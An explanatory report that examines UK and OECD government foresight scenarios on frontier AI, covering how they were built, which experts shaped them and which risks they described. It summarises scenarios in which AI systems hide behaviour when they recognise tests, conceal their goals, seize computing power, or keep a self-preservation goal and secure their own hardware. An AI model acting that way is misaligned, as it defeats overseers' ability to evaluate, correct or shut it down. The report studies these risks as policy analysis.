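# Government foresight scenarios on frontier AI and what they added

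## What are government foresight exercises on AI, and what would count as a contribution?

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures, with the aim of making better decisions now. Governments have applied it since at least the 1990s to world affairs and defence, and later to subjects such as ageing populations and net zero emissions. Since 2023 several have turned it on artificial intelligence. (With a capital F, as GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* explains, "Foresight" is also the brand name of a long-running series of British government projects.)

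Government foresight exercises on AI usually produce a set of scenarios, each a coherent account of a future that its writers consider plausible but do not predict. The fullest example comes from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It wrote five scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in 2023, and replaced them with five new ones in June 2026. American intelligence analysts, British defence planners and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, have done comparable work.

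Much in these reports will be familiar to anyone who has read AI safety research. What the officials added depends partly on what kind of document a scenario report is.

### How a scenario differs from a forecast, a risk register and a policy paper

Forecasters fit a trend to past data and extend it. They usually allow for uncertainty by varying an input such as GDP growth to produce high, middle and low projections. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for civil servants, argues that such models are based on a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable the further ahead they project, because the system changes.

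METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, tracks the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's figures of roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. A forecaster could extend that trend to 2030 to estimate the task length. A scenario writer would instead describe, for example, what the country might look like if chips ran short in 2028 and the trend flattened, or if the trend continued but employers still refused to give the work to AI.

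*Future risks of frontier AI*, the 2023 UK government paper that contained the first five scenarios, calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that works better alongside qualitative judgement. It says a forecast for AI may miss the effect of combining several AI systems, the influence of law and organisational culture, and how much of the technology the public will tolerate.

A scenario in a risk register is a single bad event with a likelihood attached, whereas a foresight scenario describes a whole world and gives no likelihood. Officials compiling a register describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each event (the worst plausible version, leaving out very unlikely extremes) and place it on a grid of likelihood and impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and five grades of impact.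 It assesses likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. It rates a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as 5–25% likely and "catastrophic" in impact, assuming that up to half the population falls ill.

AI as a whole does not fit on that grid. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that wears away at the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks, including AI, by a separate method. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also keeps an AI risk register. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a ministerial answer to Parliament, says the register includes scenarios of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems.

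A policy paper commits a government to an action, or at least proposes one. Foresight reports usually say that they do neither. GO-Science heads its 2026 scenarios "This is not a statement of policy", and the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) has a similar notice. Both sets of UK scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so that a department can add its own proposal to each future and see what changes. The first set, from 2023, also deliberately avoided largely benign futures. Together these choices meant it was bound to look grim, so it should not be taken as what officials expected.

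### Why leave out the probabilities?

GO-Science's stated reason is "deep uncertainty", a condition in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data or calculation will not resolve it. It put estimates of each scenario's likelihood outside the scope of the 2026 report. For example, when the UK government asked experts in a 2023 consultation when the first artificial general intelligence might arrive (roughly, a system that matches people across most tasks), they gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. An average of those answers would be hard to interpret.

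Officials can still use scenarios without probabilities to stress-test a policy, which means checking how it would perform in each scenario and looking for where it fails. If the scenarios had probabilities, officials could instead score each policy in each of the five futures, weight each score by that future's probability, and pick the policy with the highest total.

Suppose the government funds a retraining scheme with a tax on the profits of automation. In GO-Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, AI displaces few workers, and the scheme is merely larger than it needs to be. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large share of office and professional workers while most of the profits go overseas, so the tax raises little just when claims peak. An official who compares the two scenarios can see that the funding source is the weak point without estimating how likely the second one is.

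Scenarios postpone the judgement of how seriously to take "Transformation Economy", but somebody has to make it eventually. Fixing the scheme costs money, and whether the fix is worth buying depends on that judgement.

Some experts also give probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey, found that experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming governments and companies carry on as they are. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of severity for each risk. The figures need careful handling because the survey's examples of catastrophe include both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, and one very bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. The government that publishes no probabilities for its AI scenarios does give a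 5–25% chance of a pandemic from a disease nobody has identified. Pandemics have a historical record to estimate from, while a takeover of critical systems by AI does not, and that is probably the better defence of GO-Science's choice. "Cannot assign probabilities" is a bit strong, since governments could publish expert guesses and have decided that the guesses are too weak to base policy on.

### Frontier AI and the AI safety community

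Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the UK government adopted a definition of this kind for its 2023 paper. The models that count as frontier therefore change. Those at the frontier in October 2023 are now well behind it, and a scenario about frontier AI in 2030 concerns systems that nobody had built when the scenario was written. Not all the harms in these reports come from frontier models. For its 2026 set, GO-Science limited itself to frontier AI only when considering how capable AI becomes. On other questions, such as adoption, it also considered cheaper, narrower and slightly older systems, and one scenario centres on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

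The AI safety community is harder to define. Here the term covers researchers and organisations, in and outside AI companies, who work mainly on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They typically study misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend), loss of control, and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or lasting collapse).

In 2023 the UK government defined AI safety research more broadly, calling it "a varied discipline" and counting "responsible and trustworthy AI" as part of it. That includes much of AI ethics, which studies problems such as bias and unfair decisions by automated systems. Labour economics and security studies have also dealt with AI at length. All three are separate literatures with their own journals and citation habits, and a labour economist who models automation may never have read a paper on misalignment.

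People often work across these categories. The outside panel that reviewed the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper that the first scenarios belong to, included Paul Christiano, known for technical work on alignment, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of many claims about AI catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute is even harder to classify. It is a government body that worked with GO-Science on the 2026 scenarios, but it works on the same subject as the safety community, so an idea from its staff could be counted as an official idea or a safety researcher's.

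Whether a government report contributed anything new depends largely on how the community it is compared with is defined. Almost nothing in a report can be new to a community that includes everyone who has written about harm from AI, but if the community includes only alignment researchers, a familiar idea from economics will look like a discovery. The narrower definition is more useful, provided that one also records, each time, whether a neighbouring field already had the idea.

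### The main exercises

- 2018: the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2018), sixth edition, described the world about 30 years ahead for British defence planners.
- 2021: the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021), seventh in a series that began in 1997, set out five scenarios for world order.
- October 2023: the UK government published five scenarios for frontier AI in 2030, a week before the AI Safety Summit.
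- 2024: the Ministry of Defence extended its series to 2055 in a seventh edition, with five scenarios.
- February 2026: for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four scenarios of AI progress.
- June 2026: GO-Science replaced the 2023 scenarios with five new ones, again for 2030.

Only the 2023 and 2026 entries are specifically about AI. The defence and intelligence reports cover the whole strategic landscape and treat technology as one force among several. The time horizons also differ widely. GO-Science's manual recommends that scenarios look at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. Its 2026 scenarios are set in 2030, which is short of that minimum, though each adds a brief outlook to 2040. The shorter horizon may be unavoidable because AI is changing so quickly.

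### Four kinds of contribution

A foresight report could add to what the safety community already had in four ways. It helps to judge each one separately, because a report can fail badly on one and do well on another.

A *new risk* is a harm that does not appear in safety writing published before the report. A *new combination* joins known risks in a way nobody had described. *New evidence* is data or intelligence that others lacked. Governments ought to have an advantage in this category, since they hold tax records and intelligence reporting that outside researchers never see. A *new audience* is a group of powerful people who would not otherwise have encountered the idea.

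The "Transformation Economy" scenario is a good test case. In it, AI systems are generally safe and very productive, and they displace a large share of Britain's cognitive workers by 2030. Most of the profits go abroad, and the country ends up more dependent on the United States.

Job loss from AI is not a new risk, since job loss from machines is one of the oldest worries in economics (Keynes was writing about "technological unemployment" in 1930). The UK's own 2023 scenarios also included one called "AI disrupts the workforce". Safety researchers have given the subject much less attention than loss of control, but they haven't ignored it. In 2020, a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre of safety research, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits, which addresses at least part of the worry about who gets the money. Even if no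 safety researcher had ever touched the subject, GO-Science would only have imported a risk from economics.

The case for a new combination is stronger. Each element is familiar, but together they describe a country that loses wages, has little claim on the profits that replace them, and relies on a foreign power for the technology responsible. This differs from unemployment where the profits stay at home and the government can tax those who receive them. A combination should count only when it has a consequence of this sort that its separate parts lack, since otherwise any two risks mentioned together would qualify. Establishing whether GO-Science was the first to describe this one would require searching the economics literature as well as safety writing.

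The scenario adds little evidence so far, because a story about 2030 is not data, however carefully researched. GO-Science does mention further modelling of automation's effects on productivity and growth, with more detailed analysis under way in the government's Future of Work Unit and planned AI Economics Institute. Findings from that work could count as new evidence.

A report passes the audience test if it tells its readers something they didn't already know. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the earlier scenarios, so officials with budgets and powers are reading them. But a Treasury economist did not need a foresight report to hear about automation and jobs, and the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) had given business leaders its own four scenarios for 2030 five months before GO-Science published.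 The same economist may well never have come across the idea of an AI system that hides its aims from its developers. By this test, a report's least original material may therefore be its main contribution.

All four tests have weaknesses. The most obvious is that it is hard to show an idea is new. One earlier paper is enough to show that it isn't, but a search that finds nothing may have missed something. Safety researchers publish on forums, in blog posts and in company documents as well as in journals, and they may use different words from officials for the same harm. A claim of novelty can therefore hardly be stronger than "no earlier instance found."

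People also share ideas before publishing them. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and published in October. A researcher could have raised a risk in one of those conversations and seen it in a government paper before finishing their own, so the order of publication would credit the wrong party. The same caution applies to the OECD paper, whose acknowledgements name Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk from AI. Governments can also publish late. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), the full version of the first set, has January 2024 on its cover but came out in April 2025. AI moves fast enough that a point that was new when officials wrote it could have been stale 15 months later, when outsiders read it.

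Claims about an exercise's effect on its audience are hard to prove. GO-Science concedes in its toolkit that the benefits of futures work are often new ideas or bad ideas avoided, and that it is hard to show afterwards that the exercise was responsible.

Secrecy also makes contributions harder to judge, especially on the test of evidence. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of an internal National Security Risk Assessment, and officials keep some highly sensitive areas out of the public text. Anything that only intelligence agencies know about AI is likely to be in internal documents like that one, so a judgement based on public reports will tend to understate what governments contributed. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced in August 2025 that it was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group,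 whose main job was to write the public report *Global Trends*. The ODNI alleged that the group's draft of the 2025 edition broke professional standards to push a political agenda. If that draft contained something new on AI, it can't be counted for now because the draft is not public.

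## How were the UK scenarios built, and by whom?

GO-Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 by listing every combination of a few uncertain outcomes, removing the inconsistent ones, and asking experts to vote on the rest. It had to finish before the AI Safety Summit that November, and the UK government thanked the experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines". GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which gives the full account of the method, concedes that some evidence and perspectives may have been missed in the hurry. The 2026 scenarios kept most of this structure, so British departments still plan with scenarios shaped by choices made in a few months of 2023.

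### From 27 questions to 32 futures

The team used desk research and workshops to identify 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves, whether chips would run short, and how the public would feel about AI. It grouped these into five broader critical uncertainties, factors that are both very important to the future and very hard to predict. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

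| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; AI responds to requests under human oversight | An early artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Large technology companies control access | Start-ups and open-source developers compete, and more people run models themselves |
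| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI, and developers can interpret their models | Safety lags behind, and AI runs some critical systems anyway |
| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of daily life and the public likes it | Businesses offer few attractive AI products and the public is hostile |
| Geopolitics | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources, rules diverge and conflict rises |

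Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. If the team had kept all 27 uncertainties separate, with two outcomes each, there would have been about 134 million combinations, so it had to group them somehow. But the grouping discards far more possible futures than any later step, and it is harder to notice. For example, the table ties heavy use of AI to public approval, so neither end describes a country that uses AI constantly and resents it.

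GO-Science admits that the two-outcome axes are "an unrealistically binary simplification", and it restored some detail when writing the scenarios. For example, it gave a middling score for AI use to "AI Disrupts the Workforce", in which some sectors automate heavily and the public turns against AI.

### What the consistency check can delete

The team then used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes across several factors and removing those that contradict themselves. To find the contradictions, the team checked each factor's possible outcomes against those of every other factor. Five factors make ten pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2), and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, such as high capability with open access, so there were 40 combinations to judge.

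Making 40 judgements takes no less work than checking 32 futures directly, but each judgement is narrow enough for people to argue about. GO-Science published the outcomes that its experts thought fitted together best, along with their reasons. They expected high capability to go with controlled access, because the firms with the most computing power would lead; with poor safety, because safety and regulation tend to lag; and with low global cooperation, because of a possible arms race. They thought weak AI fitted better with open access, since open-source developers catch up when the leaders stall. These reasons are probably the most useful product of the consistency check, because officials can test each one against events.

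Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight futures, because the other three factors can be arranged in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The experts told GO-Science that cooperation is difficult when nobody controls access. Suppose they decide that open access cannot coexist with high global cooperation. This removes all eight futures with that pair, including those where AI is weak and safe and open access might hardly matter. If the experts also rule out high cooperation with poor safety, only four more futures go, because the other four with that pair have already gone, leaving 20 of the original 32.

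GO-Science ended up with 13. It did not publish the pairs it ruled out, but if it worked only by pairs it must have ruled out at least four, since no set of three leaves exactly 13. Four that form a chain would do it: A with B, B with C, C with D and D with E, where each letter stands for one outcome of a different factor. As few as four of the 40 judgements may therefore have deleted 19 of the 32 futures. (GO-Science also mentions "impact mapping" at this step. Its glossary defines that as a way to decide which features to build into a product, and it does not explain how the team applied it here.)

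Such powerful judgements needed a clear standard, but the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a loose one. It counted a scenario as plausible if the experts it spoke to generally felt it could happen. Another group of experts might have left a different 13 scenarios. GO-Science is relaxed about this in its manual, where it describes futures thinking as "as much an art as a science".

The team listed outcomes that experts found possible but unlikely by 2030 separately as "wildcards", which officials could use as sudden shocks when testing a plan. The wildcards included a leak of a leading company's models, a public movement concerned with AI sentience, and superintelligence, meaning an AI system that exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks after repeatedly improving itself. By 2026, something very close to superintelligence had become a main scenario, "Take-Off". Filtering scenarios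 by plausibility ties them to what experts currently believe, which is a drawback in a tool meant to prepare people for surprises.

### The vote, and what the five winners left out

Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios to help GO-Science identify five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The wording suggests that the vote was only advisory. GO-Science has not said how many people voted, how many votes each person had, or how many votes each scenario received.

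GO-Science scored the five selected scenarios from 1 to 5 on each factor. A 5 means high capability, open access, good safety, heavy use or close cooperation, depending on the factor.

| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
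| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The experts had linked high capability to controlled access, poor safety and low cooperation, but no scenario in the table has all four. "AI Disappoints", the scenario with weak AI, has controlled access and fairly good safety, although the experts thought the opposite combination fitted weak AI best. None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation.

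In every row, open access also comes with poor safety, and controlled access with good safety. An official testing a policy of keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies would therefore find no scenario in which those companies' systems were scored as unsafe. But the story for "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" includes a system that may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully, which seems inconsistent with its safety score of 4. GO-Science cut the equivalent score to 1 in 2026.

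Either the consistency check or the vote could have removed the missing combination, and the public record doesn't show which. If the experts ruled out pairing controlled access with poor safety, that judgement alone would have removed it. A check that compares two factors at a time can't account for a third that makes an unlikely pair plausible. For instance, a handful of well-resourced companies might release unsafe systems if their governments were racing each other, and "Take-Off" later told a similar story.

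Voting is also an odd way to get a varied set of scenarios, because if each expert simply picks favourites, the five most popular may resemble one another. Researchers can instead calculate how varied a set is. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) describes Scenario Diversity Analysis, which measures the distance between each pair of scenarios, and applies it to five storylines from climate research.

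A crude calculation for the UK set adds up the differences between two rows of the table, for a maximum of 20. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI 'Wild West'" are only 5 apart, while "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" are 11 apart, the second most different of the ten pairs. Yet GO-Science merged this last pair in 2026 because the two scenarios overlapped. Both concern very capable AI that people may not be able to control, which the scores don't reflect. The calculation would have kept both, as the vote did, so the problem seems to lie more in the factors than in the voting.

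### No new British policy, and no happy endings

Because the scenarios exclude new UK government action, each one omits a likely consequence of its own events. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", for example, attackers use AI against public services, but ministers bring in no new law. GO-Science calls it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030.

The rule applies only to the UK, so other governments can act as they like. In "Take-Off", the leading American AI companies have merged into a partnership with the state. Restricting only the UK may exaggerate British passivity, though perhaps only mildly, since the country has little control over frontier AI. In the 2026 set, "Augmented Growth" does not fit the rule easily, because the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, agree on shared safety standards, and the UK government would probably have to act to join them.

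GO-Science left out favourable futures because of the same rule. The scenarios contained no new action by the UK government, and most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require government action. The reasoning is coherent, but it means that nobody can use the 2023 set to test whether government action is needed, because the team had already removed the futures in which things went well without it.

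The five scenarios left out both the future officials would most have liked and the one they most expected. GO-Science described the desired future separately, in a "vision of a positive AI future" that lists benefits for the economy, public services, science and society but has no scores. It excluded the expected future by requiring the scenarios to be "stretching", which meant departing from what policymakers regarded as business as usual.

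In 2026 the office partly changed its mind and added "Augmented Growth", a scenario with an economic boom, stable unemployment and mostly secure AI, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. If that future is plausible without new British policy, the 2023 reasoning was too strict. But the scenario arguably depends on the international standards, which are also government action.

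### Did GO-Science repeat the process in 2026?

The Government Office for Science says that its 2026 scenarios "use the same methodology" as the first set. It describes new desk research, workshops and peer review, and it entirely rewrote the evidence and the stories. It does not report a new elimination or vote. The figures 32 and 13 appear in the 2026 report only in its account of what happened in 2023.

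The team reviewed the old critical uncertainties and decided that they still captured the main questions, with some changes. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs, and this brought the number of factors to six. It also moved shortages of chips and data to the capability factor and changed "safety" to "security".

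Separating out jobs was a clear improvement because it undid one of the awkward groupings of 2023. The security factor still has a similar problem, since a single score covers both AI systems that evade human control and people who misuse AI systems that work as intended. In "Take-Off", the leading system hides its own goals but has safeguards that stand up well to users who try to get round them, and a single score of 1 covers both facts.

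Each of the six factors now has a five-point scale, running from the lowest to the highest outcome that GO-Science thinks plausible for 2030. Even the lowest capability score, 1, means AI well ahead of what existed when the team wrote the report. Five levels on six factors allow 15,625 combinations, and checking every pair of factors at every level would take 375 judgements (15 pairs with 25 combinations each). Using only the two ends of each scale would cut this to 64 combinations and 60 judgements, compared with 32 combinations and 40 judgements in 2023.

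The team appears to have built the new scenarios by editing the 2023 set. According to its own comparison table, four of the five, all but "Augmented Growth", have a close predecessor in that set. The team then sorted the five by the speed of AI progress, which slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one.

Editing is a reasonable way to update a tool that departments already use, and it takes less work than starting again. But it isn't quite "the same methodology", because it skips the grid, exclusions and vote that made the 2023 selection systematic. A new grid might also have revealed a gap. The only 2026 scenario that scores 5 for capability scores 1 for security, so officials have no scenario in which extremely advanced AI does what its developers intend. They would need one to separate the effects of very capable AI from those of AI with hidden aims.

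The comparison table shows access in "Slow Burn" rising from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself gives a 3, so the scores are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

### Who were the experts?

Official documents give three different numbers of experts for 2023: over 30, over 50 and over 70. They describe overlapping groups, and mostly reconcile:

- *Over 30* is the UK government's count of people from industry and academia whose insights went into the scenarios. The acknowledgements in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) name 29 outside experts.
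- *Over 50* covers everyone who contributed to the October 2023 risk paper, in which the scenarios first appeared. It names 50 people, including all 29 of the scenario advisers, along with the Alan Turing Institute and three national academies.
- *Over 70* covers both publications and includes policymakers, most of whom the acknowledgements list by department and not by name.

The 2026 report repeats the figure "over 70" for the original scenarios, which readers could easily take to mean 70 outside specialists. None of the three figures is the number of people who voted.

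Of the 50 people named in the risk paper, 15 worked for companies that develop AI. Seven were at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and one of its founders, Shane Legg. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Stability AI and Conjecture, a London start-up led by Connor Leahy, who has campaigned for strict limits on advanced AI. Eight of the 29 people on the shorter scenario list were company staff, six of them from Google DeepMind. Nobody from OpenAI or Conjecture is on that list, so although they commented on the paper, there is no public sign that they helped build the scenarios.

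The AI safety community was well represented outside the companies too. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Charlotte Stix advised Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. All three are on both lists, as is Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh who has argued that talk of superhuman AI distracts from more immediate harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, another critic of the focus on extinction, is listed only in the risk paper. Many of the other advisers, including three medical researchers from Birmingham and several roboticists, belong to neither group.

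Staff from 20 government bodies, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, also contributed to the scenarios. They may well have brought knowledge that outside researchers lacked, but the published text does not identify any.

In the risk paper, the UK government warned that many people who predict the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence have a commercial stake in it, and that this was "highly likely" to influence what industry figures say in public and in private. It still had good reason to consult industry figures, because outsiders could not see inside the leading companies' models. It did not explain how it weighed a company scientist's view of a plausible future against a clinician's.

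Neither 2023 list includes a trade union, consumer group or civil liberties organisation, although one scenario is about people losing their jobs. GO-Science commissioned research with 32 members of the public, but they responded to the five scenarios and did not help choose them.

For 2026 the Government Office for Science named 16 outside experts. Five of them had also been on the 2023 lists:

- Shane Legg of Google DeepMind
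- Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford
- Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia
- Jessica Montgomery, who works on AI at Cambridge
- Hamish Hobbs, who had moved from the OECD to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks

The other 11 were new. Only two of the 16 worked for companies that develop AI (Legg, and Francesca Rossi of IBM). The list included more people who study the economic effects of AI, such as Diane Coyle and Sam Manning, but again no one from a union.

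The outsiders may also have had less influence than in 2023. The 2026 acknowledgements list them as peer reviewers and advisers, whereas the scenario workshop participants they list are 13 government departments and bodies. The AI Security Institute also had a member on the project team, so safety expertise had to some extent moved inside the government.

### Shared expertise or a closed circle?

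Hobbs is the clearest example of how people and ideas move between official exercises. He contributed to the UK risk paper in 2023, while he was a consultant in the OECD's foresight unit. His colleague Dexter Docherty advised on both the paper and the scenarios.

The OECD was preparing its own exercise at the same time. In August 2023 it began surveying experts on 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions. Hobbs explained how the results would feed into scenarios, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). Hobbs and colleagues published four scenarios in February 2026, which Hobbs drafted in close collaboration with Docherty. Four months later GO-Science cited their paper in its new report and thanked Hobbs for his advice.

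Another link is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. According to the OECD (2025), its futures group discussed an earlier edition in November 2024 at a meeting opened by Karine Perset, who later co-wrote the OECD scenarios. The scenario paper thanks Bengio, among others. It contributed to the 2026 edition of his report, according to a summary of the paper in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. GO-Science also cites the 2026 edition and, in its reference list, credits the 2025 edition to the UK government.

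This could simply be because the field is small. Few people know both AI and scenario methods, and a government that avoided anyone who had advised another government would get worse advice. Most of the 2026 reviewers were new, and the 2023 advisers disagreed with one another about fundamental questions, including whether artificial general intelligence was possible. The 2026 reference list has well over a hundred works, from sources as varied as the Office for National Statistics and Goldman Sachs. It includes some of the reviewers' own work, such as the paper Legg co-wrote that supplies the definition of artificial general intelligence, but this is common when specialists review work in their own field.

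The case for calling this a closed circle depends more on how others will read the documents than on the people involved. Of the OECD paper, the International AI Safety Report and the GO-Science scenarios, Hobbs drafted one and advised on another, and his draft fed into the third. A minister's adviser who finds similar futures in all three might wrongly conclude that three separate bodies reached the same view independently. The documents could all be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be.

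The participant lists fit the idea of shared expertise better than that of a closed circle, which would be unlikely to replace 11 of 16 reviewers or invite its critics. However, the trail of citations is a good reason not to treat these reports as independent evidence. It also makes the origin of any particular idea hard to establish. The OECD group held its November 2024 meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. GO-Science names its advisers but does not attribute particular suggestions to them. When a risk from the safety literature appears in a UK scenario, the published record usually doesn't show whether a safety researcher suggested it or an official read about it.

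## Which risks did the 2023 UK report describe, and whose ideas were they?

Nearly every risk in the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) had appeared in print before. The office took its account of existential risk from AI safety researchers, its account of biased decisions from AI ethics, and most of the rest from economics and security work. Compared with its sources, the office usually described AI as needing more abilities before it becomes dangerous, and it replaced the fear that one company might rule the world with the fear that the company's software might fail.

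### Five futures for 2030

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers worried about concentrated power leave the big companies and join open-source projects. In the late 2020s, open-source developers link several systems into agents that can plan, learn new software and pursue a goal unsupervised. The agents sometimes seize other people's data and computing power to finish a task. Most users try to prevent this, but some have accidents, and others use the agents to attack infrastructure. By 2030, intelligence services hear of terrorist groups that want to use the agents to build bioweapons. Academics make a series of rapid discoveries with the new tools.

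In the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", AI systems mostly do what their operators expect. A shortage of data centres has pushed the leading companies towards narrower AI, which automates work in IT, accounting and transport. Those sectors need fewer people, and unemployment and poverty rise. The winners are a new class of "AI managers" who oversee the systems.

"AI 'Wild West'" is mostly about crime. Many suppliers, some of them in authoritarian states, offer moderately capable AI. Criminals use it to clone voices and faces, defraud the public and steal trade secrets, and the authorities struggle with the volume. So much of the content on the internet is synthetic that people worry about the historical record.

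In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a company launches what it calls an artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed safety checks, some employers shorten the working week, and most people like the system. But evaluators cannot tell whether their results reflect its real behaviour, because it may hide things when it recognises a test. It may also be able to run its own training, and some researchers fear that it could improve itself into a superintelligence that nobody controls.

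In the "AI Disappoints" scenario, AI systems still make factual errors and fail at multi-step tasks in 2030. Investors move to fusion and quantum computing. Some companies hide their products' use of AI in case it puts customers off, and safety researchers make several breakthroughs while AI progress is slow.

Only "Knife's Edge" mentions existential risk, and it leaves the question open. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which GO-Science cites, tells a similar story and takes it further. An AI system learns to pass every safety test while keeping a goal of self-preservation, and the company releases it. People supervise it less and less, until switching it off would be too disruptive. It then stops trying to please them and starts to secure its own hardware. The GO-Science version ends about halfway through this plot. This makes it more useful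 to officials, because there is still something to decide, but it leaves out the part that worries safety researchers most.

The idea of agents seizing computing power, as they do in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", also has precedent in safety writing. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and protect itself, because both help with most goals. In the scenario, the agents seize computing power only as a side effect of putting their task first.

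### Eight categories with no citations

GO-Science expected future risks to fall into eight categories:

- AI gives a malicious person new capabilities.
- Somebody without malice misapplies AI.
- A model does its intended job badly, for example by making biased decisions.
- AI systems interact with one another and produce outcomes nobody intended.
- AI interacts with society, politics or the economy in harmful ways.
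- People lose control of an autonomous model, which then takes harmful actions.
- People come to rely on AI systems and cannot undo it.
- Public concern about AI reduces its benefits.

The report cited no source for its list of risks, which it based on "the risks evident today". Much of the list fits a scheme that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. In that scheme, as summarised in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), AI can do harm through misuse or accidents, or "structurally", by changing its surroundings for the worse even if nobody abuses it and nothing breaks. Malicious users fall under misuse, models that are misapplied or perform badly fall under accidents, and harmful interactions fall under structural risk.

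The concern about bias came from AI ethics. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about bias in computer systems in 1996. GO-Science said that internet training data contains too much misogynistic, ageist and white supremacist material, citing a well-known 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues.

Misuse has a more mixed origin, since security specialists and safety researchers wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* together in 2018. Two of its authors, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, later advised GO-Science. GO-Science and safety researchers both took their concern about job loss from economics. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1952 that machines would replace more and more workers.

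The last category, public concern, differs from the others because none of the safety works that GO-Science cited treats public worry about AI as a danger in itself. It is a more natural fear for a government, and British officials had already seen the public reject genetically modified crops. The main discussion paper for the summit, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), went further and called a loss of trust in AI "the overarching risk", because it would "permanently deny us and future generations" the benefits. The wording closely resembles that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Whether or not they meant to, the officials were using the language of existential risk to warn against too little AI.

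### Three routes to catastrophe

GO-Science described three ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe: misalignment, a single point of failure, and overreliance. It credited them jointly to Hendrycks and colleagues, to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and to von Wendt and colleagues (2023), in *Paths to failure*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. (On the web version, the note numbers at this point run one ahead of the reference list. Anyone who follows them literally will find Hendrycks and colleagues cited for the worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.)

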